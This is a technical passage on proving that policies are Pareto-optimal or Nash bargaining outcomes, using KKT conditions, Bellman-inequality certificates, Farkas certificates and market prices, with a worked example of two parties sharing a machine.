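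If lotteries are allowed, the test is a linear program, and when its result is 0, the dual solution gives a set of weights. For example, the coin-toss policy is worth (5.6, 5.6). With weights of 1 for A and 1.5 for B, the same 2:3 ratio as before, no policy scores above 14. A policy that leaves neither A nor B worse off than the coin toss gives B at least 5.6, so its unweighted total is at most 14 − 0.5 × 5.6 = 11.2. The coin-toss policy already has that total, so no such policy improves on it.

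Each weight in this proof is 1 plus a multiplier. The 1 appears because the test counts each party's improvement once. The multiplier, which is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, comes from the constraint that the party must not lose. Multipliers on such constraints can't be negative, so every weight is at least 1, which also shows why Isermann's linear problems always have positive weights.

*Multiple objective linear programming over the probability simplex* (Mifrani, 2024) gives a more specialised procedure for lotteries over a fixed list of policies. The paper covers problems in which each solution is a probability distribution and the objectives are linear. The procedure can test any lottery for Pareto optimality, not only those that put all the probability on one policy.

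### The KKT conditions

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions use only the slopes of the payoffs and constraints at a single point. Let x be the list of numbers the selector controls, such as action frequencies, and write each constraint as gₖ(x) ≤ 0. The gradient ∇uᵢ points in the direction in which party i's payoff rises fastest. A point x* satisfies the conditions if there are weights wᵢ and multipliers μₖ that meet the four requirements below.

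| Condition | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| gₖ(x*) ≤ 0 for every k | The selector is allowed to choose x*. |
| wᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero, and μₖ ≥ 0 | No party's loss counts as a benefit, and no constraint gets credit for being broken. |
| Σ wᵢ∇uᵢ(x*) = Σ μₖ∇gₖ(x*) | To first order, any move that raises the weighted payoff breaks a constraint. |
| μₖgₖ(x*) = 0 for every k | Only constraints with no slack at x* can have positive multipliers. |

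For the shared machine, we can let x be the payoff vector (a, b). The triangle's three edges give the constraints 2a + 3b ≤ 28, 2a + b ≤ 20 and a + b ≥ 10. The gradients of the two payoffs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the left side of the third condition is the pair of weights.

At (5.6, 5.6), only the first constraint has no slack. Its gradient is (2, 3), so the weights must be in that ratio. At (8, 4), the first two constraints have no slack, and their gradients are (2, 3) and (2, 1). A multiplier of 1/4 on each gives weights of (1, 1), the same weights used to prove fast-then-repair optimal. At (6, 4), only a + b ≥ 10 has no slack. Written as 10 − a − b ≤ 0, it has the gradient (−1, −1). No non-negative multiple of that is a valid pair of weights, so the conditions fail, as expected for a dominated policy.

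The conditions prove global optimality if every uᵢ is concave and every gₖ is convex. For any allowed x,

Σ wᵢuᵢ(x) ≤ Σ wᵢuᵢ(x*) + Σ μₖ∇gₖ(x*)·(x − x*) ≤ Σ wᵢuᵢ(x*) + Σ μₖgₖ(x) ≤ Σ wᵢuᵢ(x*).

The first step holds because a concave function never rises above its tangent, and the third condition lets us replace the payoff gradients with constraint gradients. The second step uses the convexity of the constraints and the fourth condition. The last step holds because x is allowed and the multipliers aren't negative. So x* maximises the weighted sum, which makes it weakly Pareto-optimal, and Pareto-optimal if every weight is positive.

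Concavity is sufficient but not necessary. *Multiobjective Programming and Weighting Scalar Problem* (2025) cites a similar theorem for invex functions, which satisfy the tangent inequality with some other vector in place of x − x*. This vector must be the same for every objective.

### Neural-network policies

If the policy is a neural network, x is the list of its parameters, which are usually unconstrained. Without constraints, the KKT conditions reduce to Σ wᵢ∇uᵢ = 0 for some non-negative weights that aren't all zero. A policy that satisfies this equation is called Pareto-stationary. Equivalently, no small change in the parameters raises every party's payoff to first order. The payoffs are generally not concave in the parameters, and Hairi and colleagues say that researchers often settle for Pareto stationarity because finding even a weakly Pareto-optimal policy is NP-hard in such cases.

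Multiple-gradient methods search for such policies. At each step they calculate the shortest weighted average of the parties' gradients. If that average isn't zero, a small enough step along it increases every payoff. If it is zero, the policy is Pareto-stationary and the method stops. *A block coordinate descent method for nonconvex multiobjective optimization under Hölder continuity* (2026) traces the idea to Fliege and Svaiter's steepest descent method, and notes that coming within ε of stationarity takes at most on the order of 1/ε² steps.

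Developers now apply related methods to language models. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) uses one to align a model with several objectives at once. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) trains agents that use software tools, but its convergence theorem establishes only Pareto stationarity, not Pareto optimality.

A Pareto-stationary policy can be far from optimal. Suppose a small network with two parameters runs the shared machine. The first, p, is the probability of going fast in "normal". The second, y, goes through a rectified unit, a common network component that outputs 0 when its input is negative. The unit's output, capped at 1, is the probability of repairing a worn machine.

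At p = 1/3 and y = −1, the controller never repairs, and its policy is worth (6, 4). A small change in y has no effect, because the unit's output stays at 0. A small increase in p helps A as much as it hurts B. Equal weights therefore make the weighted gradient zero, so the policy is Pareto-stationary. But fast-then-repair (p = 1, y = 1) dominates it, and p = 10/13 with y = 1 is strictly better for both parties.

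The trap comes from the network rather than the machine. If the selector could adjust the repair probability directly, raising it from 0 to 0.1 and raising p by 0.035 would change the payoffs to about (6.06, 4.09). Lu and colleagues prove more generally that if a policy lists its action probabilities state by state and isn't optimal for any weights, including negative ones, then arbitrarily small changes to those probabilities can move its payoffs in any direction.

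For policies of this form, stationarity can imply optimality even though the payoffs aren't concave in the probabilities. This is due to gradient dominance, a property that limits how far a policy can be from optimal when first-order changes offer little improvement. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits the result for ordinary reinforcement learning to Agarwal and colleagues and extends it to environments that react to the policy. A weighted sum of the parties' rewards is itself an ordinary reward, so a policy that is stationary for some set of weights maximises that weighted sum.

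The argument requires the controller to have some chance of visiting every state that matters. Suppose the controller always goes slow, and would keep running the machine if it were ever worn. With equal weights, its total is 10, and no small change raises that to first order, even though going fast and then repairing reaches 12. A small chance of going fast would only shift payoff from B to A, and a small chance of repairing has no effect because the machine never wears out.

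Recent convergence theorems for multi-objective reinforcement learning also require more than stationarity. *Variance Reduced Policy Gradient Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves convergence to a global optimum of a combined objective, but only under two assumptions beyond those of its stationarity result. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* proves that its method's objective value converges to the optimum, then presents the neural-network version as an implementation sketch.

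Even where stationarity implies Pareto optimality, it may imply only weak Pareto optimality. If one party's gradient is zero, putting all the weight on that party satisfies the stationarity condition, so a multiple-gradient method stops even if the others could still gain. *Toward Finding Strong Pareto Optimal Policies in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* identifies this weakness when several agents learn together. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) cites a 1980 theorem by Mukai that, for minimisation problems, stationarity guarantees weak Pareto optimality when the objectives are convex, but guarantees full Pareto optimality only when they are strictly convex.

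A selector can still train a neural network and then prove that the resulting policy is optimal by comparing its payoffs with what the world model allows, without analyzing the network's parameters. The weights from the stationary point are a natural first choice for this comparison. For the trapped controller, these weights are equal, and the policy scores 10 when 12 is possible. The weights therefore don't show whether the policy is Pareto-optimal, but Benson's test then finds fast-then-repair. If the highest possible score had also been 10, the policy would have been Pareto-optimal.

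## Value functions as proofs for sequential policies

We showed that no policy scores more than 28 with weights of 2 and 3 by comparing the corners of the triangle. For a machine with 50 states, the achievable set could have too many corners to list, but the selector can still prove this kind of limit by attaching one number to each state. The checker can then confirm the limit without knowing the set's shape.

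### One number per state

Let w·r(s, a) be the weighted reward for taking action a in state s, and let γ be the discount factor, which is 1/2 for the shared machine. Suppose a function h gives each state a number such that, for every state s and every action a,

h(s) ≥ w·r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and E averages over what it might be. Then no policy that starts in s₀ has a weighted payoff above h(s₀).

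To prove this, we apply the inequality to the first step, which shows that h(s₀) is at least the expected reward of that step plus γ times the expected h of the second state. We then apply it to the second state, the third, and so on. After T steps, h(s₀) is at least the expected discounted reward so far plus γᵀ times the expected h of the current state. With finitely many states, that last term goes to zero as T grows, so h(s₀) is at least the policy's weighted payoff.

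Because the inequality holds for every action, the proof covers any policy, including one that randomizes or uses the full history. But the objective must be a sum over steps, so the proof doesn't directly cover Nash's product of gains or the logarithm of that product.

For the shared machine with weights (2, 3), we can take h(normal) = 28 and h(worn) = 32.

| State and action | Weighted reward | Half of h at the next state | Sum | h at this state |
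|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal, fast | 12 | 16 | 28 | 28 |
| normal, slow | 14 | 14 | 28 | 28 |
| worn, repair | 18 | 14 | 32 | 32 |
| worn, run on | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |

No sum exceeds the h beside it, so no policy that starts in "normal" scores more than 28. Fast-then-repair scores 28, and both weights are positive, so it is Pareto-optimal. This proof needs four inequalities. A proof for a machine with 50 states and two actions in each would need 100, although the machine has 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies.

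These are Bellman inequalities, and the smallest h that satisfies them is the optimal value function, which gives the highest weighted payoff available from each state. A larger h that satisfies them still gives a valid bound. When only A mattered, our bound of 12 on A's payoff amounted to setting h to 12 in both states. Setting h(normal) = 10 and h(worn) = 8 also satisfies the inequalities and lowers the bound to 10, which is the payoff fast-then-run-on achieves. The lower value for "worn" accounts for the penalty for wear, which the first bound left out.

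If h violates some of the inequalities, and the largest violation is ε, adding ε/(1 − γ) to every value repairs them all, because the left side of each inequality rises by that amount and the right side by only γ times that amount. For example, with weights (2, 3), the guess h(normal) = 26 and h(worn) = 32 violates the inequality for "fast" by 2 and the one for "slow" by 1. Adding 4 to both values gives a valid bound of 30, which leaves an optimality gap of 2 for fast-then-repair. The selector can therefore start from rough values, such as those a learning algorithm produces, as long as someone establishes the largest violation.

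### Which actions an optimal policy may take

The lowest bound comes from a linear program that minimises h(s₀) subject to the Bellman inequalities. The dual is a search over policies, each described by its occupancy measure q(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Fast-then-repair goes fast on steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so q(normal, fast) = 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. It repairs one step later each time, so q(worn, repair) = 2/3. Multiplying these by the rewards gives back (8, 4).

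In an occupancy measure, the total for each state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from earlier steps. For "normal", this is 4/3 = 1 + 1/2 × 2/3. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes that any non-negative numbers that meet this condition are the occupancy measure of some policy. Choosing the best policy is therefore the same as choosing the best q that meets the condition, which is a linear program. By linear-programming duality, the highest weighted payoff equals the lowest bound, so every policy that maximises a weighted sum in a finite discounted MDP has a certificate with no gap.

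In *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, Mifrani and Noll (2025) give the corresponding linear program for a process that stops after a fixed number of steps. They prove that Pareto-optimal policies correspond to the program's Pareto-optimal solutions. In that setting, h must have a value for each state at each step. *Measurized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) states the duality for more general state spaces, under conditions on the rewards and transitions.

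The slack of an action is the amount by which its Bellman inequality has room to spare. In the table, only "run on" has any, and its slack is 8. For every policy π,

h(s₀) − w·u(π) = Σ q(s, a) × slack(s, a),

where u(π) is the policy's payoff vector and the sum covers all states and actions. The gap is therefore zero exactly when the policy never takes an action that has slack. This is complementary slackness. Fast-then-run-on has q(worn, run on) = 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1, so it falls short of 28 by 8, which agrees with its score of 20. Always slow, fast-then-repair and the coin-toss policy never run on a worn machine. The same h therefore proves that all three are Pareto-optimal, and the checker doesn't even need to calculate their payoffs.

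A solver that stops early returns only an approximate q. *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* (2017) shows that the duality gap bounds how much worse than optimal the resulting policy can be.

### Farkas certificates

Baier and colleagues apply the same duality to the probability of reaching a goal, without discounting. Suppose each party i wants the system to end in one of its goal states Gᵢ, and λᵢ is a bound on the probability that it does. A selector might claim that some policy meets all the bounds, or that no policy beats them all. Certificates for both claims come from Farkas' lemma, which pairs each system of linear inequalities with another so that exactly one of the two has a solution.

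To prove that some policy meets all the bounds, the selector supplies a non-negative number y(s, a) for each state and action, the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state. The checker confirms that the total for each state is no more than the probability of starting there plus the expected number of arrivals, and that the flow into each party's goals is at least λᵢ. The policy chooses actions in each state with probability proportional to y.

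To prove that no policy beats all the bounds, the selector supplies a non-negative weight zᵢ for each party, not all zero, and a number x(s) for each state that isn't a goal. For every state s and action a, they must satisfy

x(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s′) + Σ zᵢ P(Gᵢ | s, a),

where P gives the transition probabilities, the first sum covers the possible next states that aren't goals, and the second covers the parties. This is a Bellman inequality in which the reward for each step is the weighted probability of reaching a goal. If a policy reaches the goals with probabilities pᵢ, then Σ zᵢpᵢ can't exceed x at the starting state. The checker also confirms that x at the starting state is at most Σ zᵢλᵢ. A policy that beat every bound would make Σ zᵢpᵢ larger than Σ zᵢλᵢ, so no such policy exists. If x at the starting state is strictly less than Σ zᵢλᵢ, no policy can even meet all the bounds.

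If the bounds are the chosen policy's own probabilities, this proves that the policy is weakly Pareto-optimal. Proving full Pareto optimality requires every zᵢ to be positive, as with any weighted sum. Baier and colleagues' claim requires only that z isn't all zeros, so a checker for Pareto optimality would also have to test that every weight is positive. Because the problem is linear, every Pareto-optimal policy in this setting has a certificate that passes, by Isermann's theorem.

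We can use these certificates for the shared machine by replacing discounting with a chance of shutdown. Suppose the machine shuts down after each step with probability 1/2. When it does, it ends in A's goal with probability equal to A's reward for that step divided by 6, in B's goal with probability equal to B's reward for that step divided by 6, and otherwise in neither. Every policy then reaches the two goals with probabilities equal to its old payoffs divided by 12. For fast-then-repair, these probabilities are 2/3 for A's goal and 1/3 for B's.

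With z = (2, 3), we divide the old h by 12 to get x(normal) = 7/3 and x(worn) = 8/3. For "fast", the right side of the inequality is 1/2 × 8/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 7/3, as required, and the other three actions also satisfy the inequality. The weighted sum of the bounds is 2 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 7/3, the same as x(normal). Both weights are positive, so this proves again that fast-then-repair is Pareto-optimal. The matching y is the occupancy measure we found earlier, with 4/3 for "fast" and 2/3 for "repair".

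For long-run averages, the certificate contains two numbers per state instead of one. In the standard theory, these are the gain, which is the long-run average reward, and the bias, which is the expected deviation from that average before the process settles.

Baier and colleagues tested a Python prototype on models that included network protocols, dining philosophers and a network of sensors. The models had between 184 and 14,727 states, and the queries had two to five objectives. For every model and type of query, solving for the certificate took less than two seconds on average. Building the linear program often took much longer. For a model of network address configuration with 12,881 states, it took 72 seconds, while solving for the certificates took 0.05 seconds. Storm, an established model checker, answered most of the same queries in under 0.1 seconds, but without certificates. The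 queries came from earlier verification research, so the experiments didn't test claims that a particular policy was Pareto-optimal.

The failures came in an optional extra task, finding the smallest part of each model that would establish the result by itself. This search is much harder, and the solver had a five-minute limit. For claims that some policy meets all the bounds, it timed out on every query for a shared-coin model with only 400 states. When the search finished, or returned its best result so far, the part it found ranged from 0.2% of the model to all of it.

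### Properties of endless runs

A party may care about a pattern over time that no single goal state captures, such as the controller repairing the machine infinitely often. The ω-regular properties are the conditions on infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends the certificates to these properties.

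Their method first combines the MDP with automata that track the properties. It then finds end components, which are sets of states that a policy can stay in forever while still being able to reach any state in the set from any other. Whether a run satisfies the properties depends on what happens in the end component where it settles. For each of the largest end components, the method determines which combinations of properties a policy can satisfy there. It then collapses the component into a single state with an exit for each such combination. This turns the original query into one about reaching goals, and y or (x, z) can certify the answer.

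The checker must also confirm that the collapsing was correct. To show that a set of states is connected, the selector picks one state as the root and gives every state in the set two whole numbers, both zero at the root. In every other state, some action can lead to a state with a smaller first number, so there is a path to the root. Every other state can also be reached from a state with a smaller second number, so there is a path back from the root. These certificates grow linearly with the size of the model.

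A claim about every policy also requires proof that certain combinations of properties can't all hold in an end component. These proofs grow exponentially with the number of properties. Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable end component exists is NP-complete, so short proofs that none exists are unlikely in general. If each party contributes a property, optimality certificates could become very large even for a modest number of parties.

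The 2025 experiments used a faster C++ tool that calculated with exact fractions. Each run had a ten-minute limit.

| Test | Instances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying the division into end components | 167 | Added less than 25% to the running time for about 88% of models. Some models took almost twice as long or timed out, and these had more than 15 million states or many components. |
| Certifying multi-objective queries | 165 | At most doubled the running time for many queries, with a few much slower cases. |
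| Certifying the probability of reaching one goal | 72 | Slower than a tool for fixed-point certificates, which handle only one objective. |
| Finding the smallest sufficient part of a 128-state Markov chain | 12 | The new method finished 9 and the older one finished 3. |

The fixed-point certificates have one advantage besides speed, which is that their developers also supplied a formally verified checker.

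### Floors and multipliers

Suppose B's floor rises to 5, and the selector claims to have found the policy that is best for A among those that respect it. This is a constrained MDP, in which the controller maximises one expected payoff while keeping others above set levels. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write out the dual linear program, where the certificate consists of a value function W and a non-negative multiplier for each constraint. For our example, with a single multiplier λ, the condition is

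W(s) ≥ r_A(s, a) + λ r_B(s, a) + γ E[W(s′)].

By the earlier argument, u_A + λu_B is at most W(normal) for every policy. A policy that meets the floor gives B at least 5, so it gives A at most W(normal) − 5λ. With λ = 1.5, the weights are again in the ratio 2:3, so halving the old h gives W(normal) = 14 and W(worn) = 16. A therefore gets at most 14 − 7.5 = 6.5. A lottery that picks fast-then-repair with probability 3/4 and always slow with probability 1/4 is worth (6.5, 5), so no policy that meets the floor gives A more.

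Benson's test has the same form, with total payoff as the objective and one constraint per party requiring that the party not lose. A certificate for the test therefore consists of one number per state and one multiplier per party. For the coin-toss policy, the same W proves the limit of 14 that we used in the test.

Any W and multipliers that pass the check give a valid bound, but there may be no choice that closes the gap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the usual sufficient condition for closing it, that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. In a finite MDP, linear-programming duality closes the gap as long as some policy meets the constraints, even with no room to spare. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) also uses a policy with room to spare to limit the size of the multipliers.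 In our example, always slow gives A 2 and gives B 3 more than its floor. Any multiplier λ that closes the gap must therefore satisfy 2 + 3λ ≤ 6.5, so λ is at most 1.5.

Tercan and Ozay study what happens when the starting state changes. The starting probabilities don't appear in the inequalities, so the old W and λ still give a valid bound, but it may be loose. If the machine starts worn, the certificate limits A's payoff to 16 − 7.5 = 8.5, while the best policy that meets B's floor gives A only 5.5. This dual bound was still the tightest of the three methods Tercan and Ozay compared numerically.

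### Models too large to list

A data centre with 100 copies of the shared machine has 2¹⁰⁰ joint states, so nobody can check an inequality for each one. If one controller ran all the machines and nothing linked them, we could add up a separate h for each machine, and the joint inequality would follow from the single-machine inequalities.

Suppose the technicians can repair at most 20 machines per step. This limit links the machines, but we can give it a multiplier too. With weights of 1 for A and 1 for B, we use a multiplier of 3, so we subtract 3 from the weighted reward for each repair. A machine's weighted rewards are then 6 for "fast", 5 for "slow", 3 for "repair" and 4 for "run on". The values h(normal) = 10 and h(worn) = 8 satisfy all four inequalities, so 100 machines that start in "normal" can have a total payoff of at most 1,000 after the deductions. No machine needs repair on the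 first step, and each later step has at most 20 repairs, so the discounted deductions total at most 3 × 20 × (1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 60. No policy can therefore have a total payoff above 1,000 + 60 = 1,060 before the deductions.

The controller can reach that total by making 20 machines alternate between fast and repair from the start, which earns 12 per machine. Another 20 go slow once and then alternate, for 11 each, and the remaining 60 always go slow, for 10 each. The total is 240 + 220 + 600 = 1,060, so this schedule is Pareto-optimal, and we have proved it without listing any joint states. This technique, called Lagrangian relaxation, always gives a proven bound, though in other problems the bound can be higher than any policy achieves.

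Approximate linear programming, which de Farias and Van Roy analysed in the early 2000s, is more general. The selector chooses a few features of the state, such as the number of worn machines, and restricts h to weighted combinations of them. This leaves only a few unknowns, but there is still one inequality for every state and action. If the problem has enough structure to verify every inequality, the bound is proven. De Farias and Van Roy also studied using a random sample of the inequalities. The resulting h is likely to satisfy most of the others, but if it violates any, h(s₀) could be lower than what some policy achieves. *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* (2014) notes that the sampling scheme has to suit the problem.

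*Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs* (Brown, Smith and Sun, 2010) gives another technique, which lets the controller see the future but penalizes it for using that information. Suppose the controller must set a machine for one of two equally likely kinds of job before learning which has arrived. The right setting earns 10 and the wrong one earns nothing, so any policy without foresight earns 5 on average. A controller that could see the future would always earn 10, which is a valid but loose upper bound. We can subtract a penalty equal to the actual reward minus the reward expected without foresight, which is +5 for a right setting and −5 for a wrong one. The penalty averages zero for any policy without foresight, but it removes the whole benefit of foresight, so the bound falls to 5.

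In longer problems, the penalty compares the estimated value of the next state with the average estimate over all possible next states. Any estimate gives a valid bound, and the true value function gives an exact one. *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020) builds the penalty from approximate values to assess a specific policy.

The theorem behind this bound is exact, but the bound is an average over all possible futures, which in practice is estimated from a sample. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) describes solving each sampled future with full knowledge and averaging the results. This estimate could fall below the true bound by chance, so a selector would have to report a confidence limit. The value used for each sampled future must also be the optimum or an upper bound on it, because a solver that stopped too early would make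 the estimate too low. Brown and colleagues obtained tight bounds this way for an inventory problem and for valuing financial options, using simulated policies for the lower bounds.

When the state is a continuous quantity, h can be a formula. Suppose the machine's wear is a number x between 0 and 1. With the chosen weights, running the machine earns 9 − 3x and moves x halfway to 1, while repairing it earns 4 and resets x to 0. Let h(x) = 16 − 4x. For running, the right side of the Bellman inequality is 9 − 3x + ½(16 − 2(1 + x)), which simplifies to h(x). For repairing, it is 4 + ½(16) = 12, which is at most h(x) because x is at most 1. The inequality therefore holds in every state, so no policy that starts with an unworn machine earns more than h(0) = 16. Always running the machine earns exactly 16, so that policy is optimal for these weights.

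For this h, the discounted reward collected so far plus γᵗh(xₜ) is a supermartingale under every policy, meaning that its expected next value is never greater than its current value. Researchers use supermartingale certificates to verify random systems with infinitely many states, such as programs that toss coins. Proving the inequality for every state proves the bounds, but testing it at sampled states isn't enough. Baier and colleagues discuss two recent families of these certificates for ω-regular properties. Only one is guaranteed to have a certificate whenever the claim is true, and neither handles several objectives at once.

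### Neural policies and neural value functions

The Bellman inequalities don't depend on the chosen policy, so the same kind of upper bound works for a neural-network policy. The selector still has to establish what the policy achieves. With a large model, this usually means simulation, and then the optimality gap can only be estimated statistically, even if h gives a proven upper bound. Alternatively, a proof that the network never takes an action whose Bellman inequality has slack would show, by complementary slackness, that the gap is zero.

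Some theorems bound the loss from restricting policies to neural networks. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) shows that if the networks can approximate any policy to within an error ε, the best value its multiplier method can find with them is below the unrestricted optimum by at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ). This supports training with multipliers, but it doesn't certify a particular trained policy, because training may stop well short of the best network.

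In some models, even the reward for a single step is the answer to a hard optimisation problem, and the solver may return only the best solution it has found and an upper limit on the optimal value. *On Exact Dual and Mixed-Integer Reformulations for Finite Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives an optimality gap for the whole process from these local results. In one example, using the separate limits for each local problem bounds the overall gap at about 2.73%, while using only the largest local gap gives a bound of 20%.

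A neural network can also supply h. If a verification program proves that h violates the inequalities by at most ε in every state, adding ε/(1 − γ) to h makes them hold, which proves the bound. With a discount factor of 0.99, this correction is 100 times ε, so a violation of 0.01 adds 1 to the bound.

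## Proving that a policy is the Nash bargaining outcome

The Bellman inequalities can prove that a policy is the Nash bargaining outcome, even though they bound weighted sums of the parties' payoffs and Nash's rule maximises a product of gains, which isn't a sum over steps. They can do this because the policy's own payoffs determine which weighted sum to bound.

### Nash's conditions

Besides weak Pareto optimality, Nash required a bargaining rule to meet three other conditions. The choice can't depend on the units or the zero point of anyone's payoffs. If the situation is symmetric, the parties must gain equally. If the rule picks a point from a set of possible bargains, it must pick the same point from any smaller set that still contains that point and the disagreement point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule breaks this last condition, which is why its choice on the shared machine changed when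 the parties removed fast-then-run-on. Nash's paper covers two parties, but *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (Vazirani, 2009) notes that the setup and the theorem extend easily to more.

A checker can use a test from the proof of Nash's theorem. Nash rescales the payoffs so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product of gains is (1, 1), then shows that no achievable point has coordinates that add up to more than 2.

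### The test

Let u be the chosen policy's payoff vector and d the disagreement point, with uᵢ > dᵢ for each of the n parties. If the achievable set is convex, u is the Nash outcome exactly when every achievable v satisfies

(v₁ − d₁)/(u₁ − d₁) + … + (vₙ − dₙ)/(uₙ − dₙ) ≤ n.

Each fraction is a party's gain under v as a multiple of its gain under u.

Suppose every v passes. If v leaves nobody below the disagreement point, its fractions are non-negative and average at most 1. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means (AM–GM), the product of n non-negative numbers is at most the nth power of their average. The product of the fractions is therefore at most 1, so v's product of gains is no larger than u's.

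Now suppose some v has a sum of n + δ, with δ > 0. If party i's fraction is xᵢ, a lottery that picks v's policy with a small probability t and u's policy otherwise multiplies party i's gain under u by 1 + t(xᵢ − 1). The product of these factors is 1 + tδ plus terms of order t² and higher, which is above 1 when t is small enough. The lottery therefore has a larger product of gains than u, so u isn't the Nash outcome. Only this half of the argument needs convexity.

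A selector who only wants to prove Pareto optimality can use any positive weights that work. Nash's rule fixes them at 1/(uᵢ − dᵢ).

Fast-then-repair is worth (8, 4), so its gains over the disagreement point (2, 0) are 6 and 4, and the weights are 1/6 and 1/4. These are the earlier weights (2, 3) divided by 12, so dividing the earlier value function by 12 gives one for these weights, with h(normal) = 7/3 and h(worn) = 8/3. This means no policy has a weighted payoff above 7/3. The disagreement point's weighted payoff is 2/6 = 1/3, so no policy's weighted gains can total more than 7/3 − 1/3 = 2. This bound equals the number of parties, so fast-then-repair passes the test, and its product of gains, 24, is the largest available.

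| Policy | Payoffs (A, B) | Product of gains | Highest test value | Proven limit on any product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even lottery: always slow or fast-then-run-on | (6, 4) | 16 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Coin toss on each visit to "normal", always repair | (5.6, 5.6) | 20.16 | 2.381 | 28.6 |
| Lottery: 80% fast-then-repair, 20% always slow | (6.8, 4.8) | 23.04 | 2.083 | 25 |
| Fast, then repair | (8, 4) | 24 | 2 | 24 |

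The coin toss and the 80:20 lottery fail the test, although both are Pareto-optimal. They score as well as fast-then-repair with weights (2, 3), but the weights calculated from their own gains are different.

### Almost the largest product

The table's last column comes from the AM–GM inequality. If the highest test value is n(1 + ε), the fractions average at most 1 + ε for every policy, so no policy's product is more than (1 + ε)ⁿ times the chosen policy's. For the 80:20 lottery, ε is about 0.042, so the largest product is at most 1.085 × 23.04 = 25.

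Other weights can give a tighter limit. Suppose that, for some positive weights, no policy's weighted gains add up to more than K. By AM–GM, the product of the unweighted gains is then at most (K/n)ⁿ divided by the product of the weights. With weights (2, 3), no policy's weighted payoffs total more than 28 and the disagreement point's total 4, so K is 24. The limit is (24/2)²/6 = 24, which proves that the 80:20 lottery's product is within about 4% of the best. Individual payoffs can still differ by more than the product does. Under the lottery, A gets 15% less than under fast-then-repair and B gets 20% more.

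With many parties, the factor (1 + ε)ⁿ becomes large. For 100 parties and ε = 0.01, it is about 2.7. The geometric mean of the gains (the nth root of their product) is easier to interpret, because even in this case no other policy can raise it by more than 1%.

### Market prices

In 1959, Eisenberg and Gale studied pari-mutuel betting on horse races, in which the final odds form a kind of consensus of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by the sizes of their bets. Their convex program also describes a market named after the economist Irving Fisher. In a Fisher market, buyer i arrives with a budget Bᵢ, and there is one unit of each good, which the seller can divide. If buyer i values a unit of good j at vᵢⱼ and receives an amount xᵢⱼ, the buyer's payoff is uᵢ = Σⱼ vᵢⱼxᵢⱼ. The Eisenberg–Gale program is to

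maximise Σ Bᵢ log uᵢ, subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every good j, and xᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

When the budgets are equal, this maximises the product of the payoffs, so it is Nash's rule with a disagreement point of zero. Cole, Devanur and colleagues (2016), in *Convex Program Duality, Fisher Markets, and Nash Social Welfare*, derive the dual, which leaving out a constant is to

minimise Σ pⱼ − Σ Bᵢ log βᵢ, subject to pⱼ ≥ vᵢⱼβᵢ for every i and j.

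Here pⱼ is the multiplier for good j's supply limit. At the optimum, βᵢ = Bᵢ/uᵢ, so when every budget is 1, the βᵢ are the weights from the Nash test.

Suppose tenants A and B divide a day's use of two servers. A values the large server at 6 and the small one at 2, while B values them at 4 and 2. The Nash outcome gives A three quarters of the large server, for a payoff of 6 × 3/4 = 4.5. B gets the other quarter and all of the small server, for a payoff of 4 × 1/4 + 2 = 3. The certificate that this is the Nash outcome consists of a price for each server.

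| Server | Price | A's value ÷ 4.5 | B's value ÷ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Small | 2/3 | 4/9 | 2/3 |

No entry in the last two columns exceeds the price in its row. In any other division of the servers, each piece therefore adds no more to the test value than its price. The prices of the two servers sum to 4/3 + 2/3 = 2, so no division has a test value above 2.

The multipliers are also market-clearing prices. Give each tenant one unit of an artificial currency. A gets the most value per unit of currency from the large server and can afford exactly three quarters of it. B gets the same value per unit of currency from both servers, so it can do no better than to buy the small one and the remaining quarter of the large one, which cost 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. Both tenants spend their whole budgets, and both servers are fully sold. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017)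 states the condition on purchases as "maximum bang per buck". Chakrabarty, Devanur and Vazirani derive the whole equilibrium from the KKT conditions in a few lines in *Rationality and Strongly Polynomial Solvability of Eisenberg-Gale Markets with Two Agents*. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) calls the optimal multipliers Gale prices.

Unequal budgets correspond to Kalai's generalisation of Nash's rule, which gives each party i a clout cᵢ and maximises the product of the parties' gains, each raised to the power cᵢ. The test then multiplies each party's fraction by its clout, and the limit becomes the total clout instead of n. On the shared machine, fast-then-repair remains the outcome as long as A's clout is between one and three times B's.

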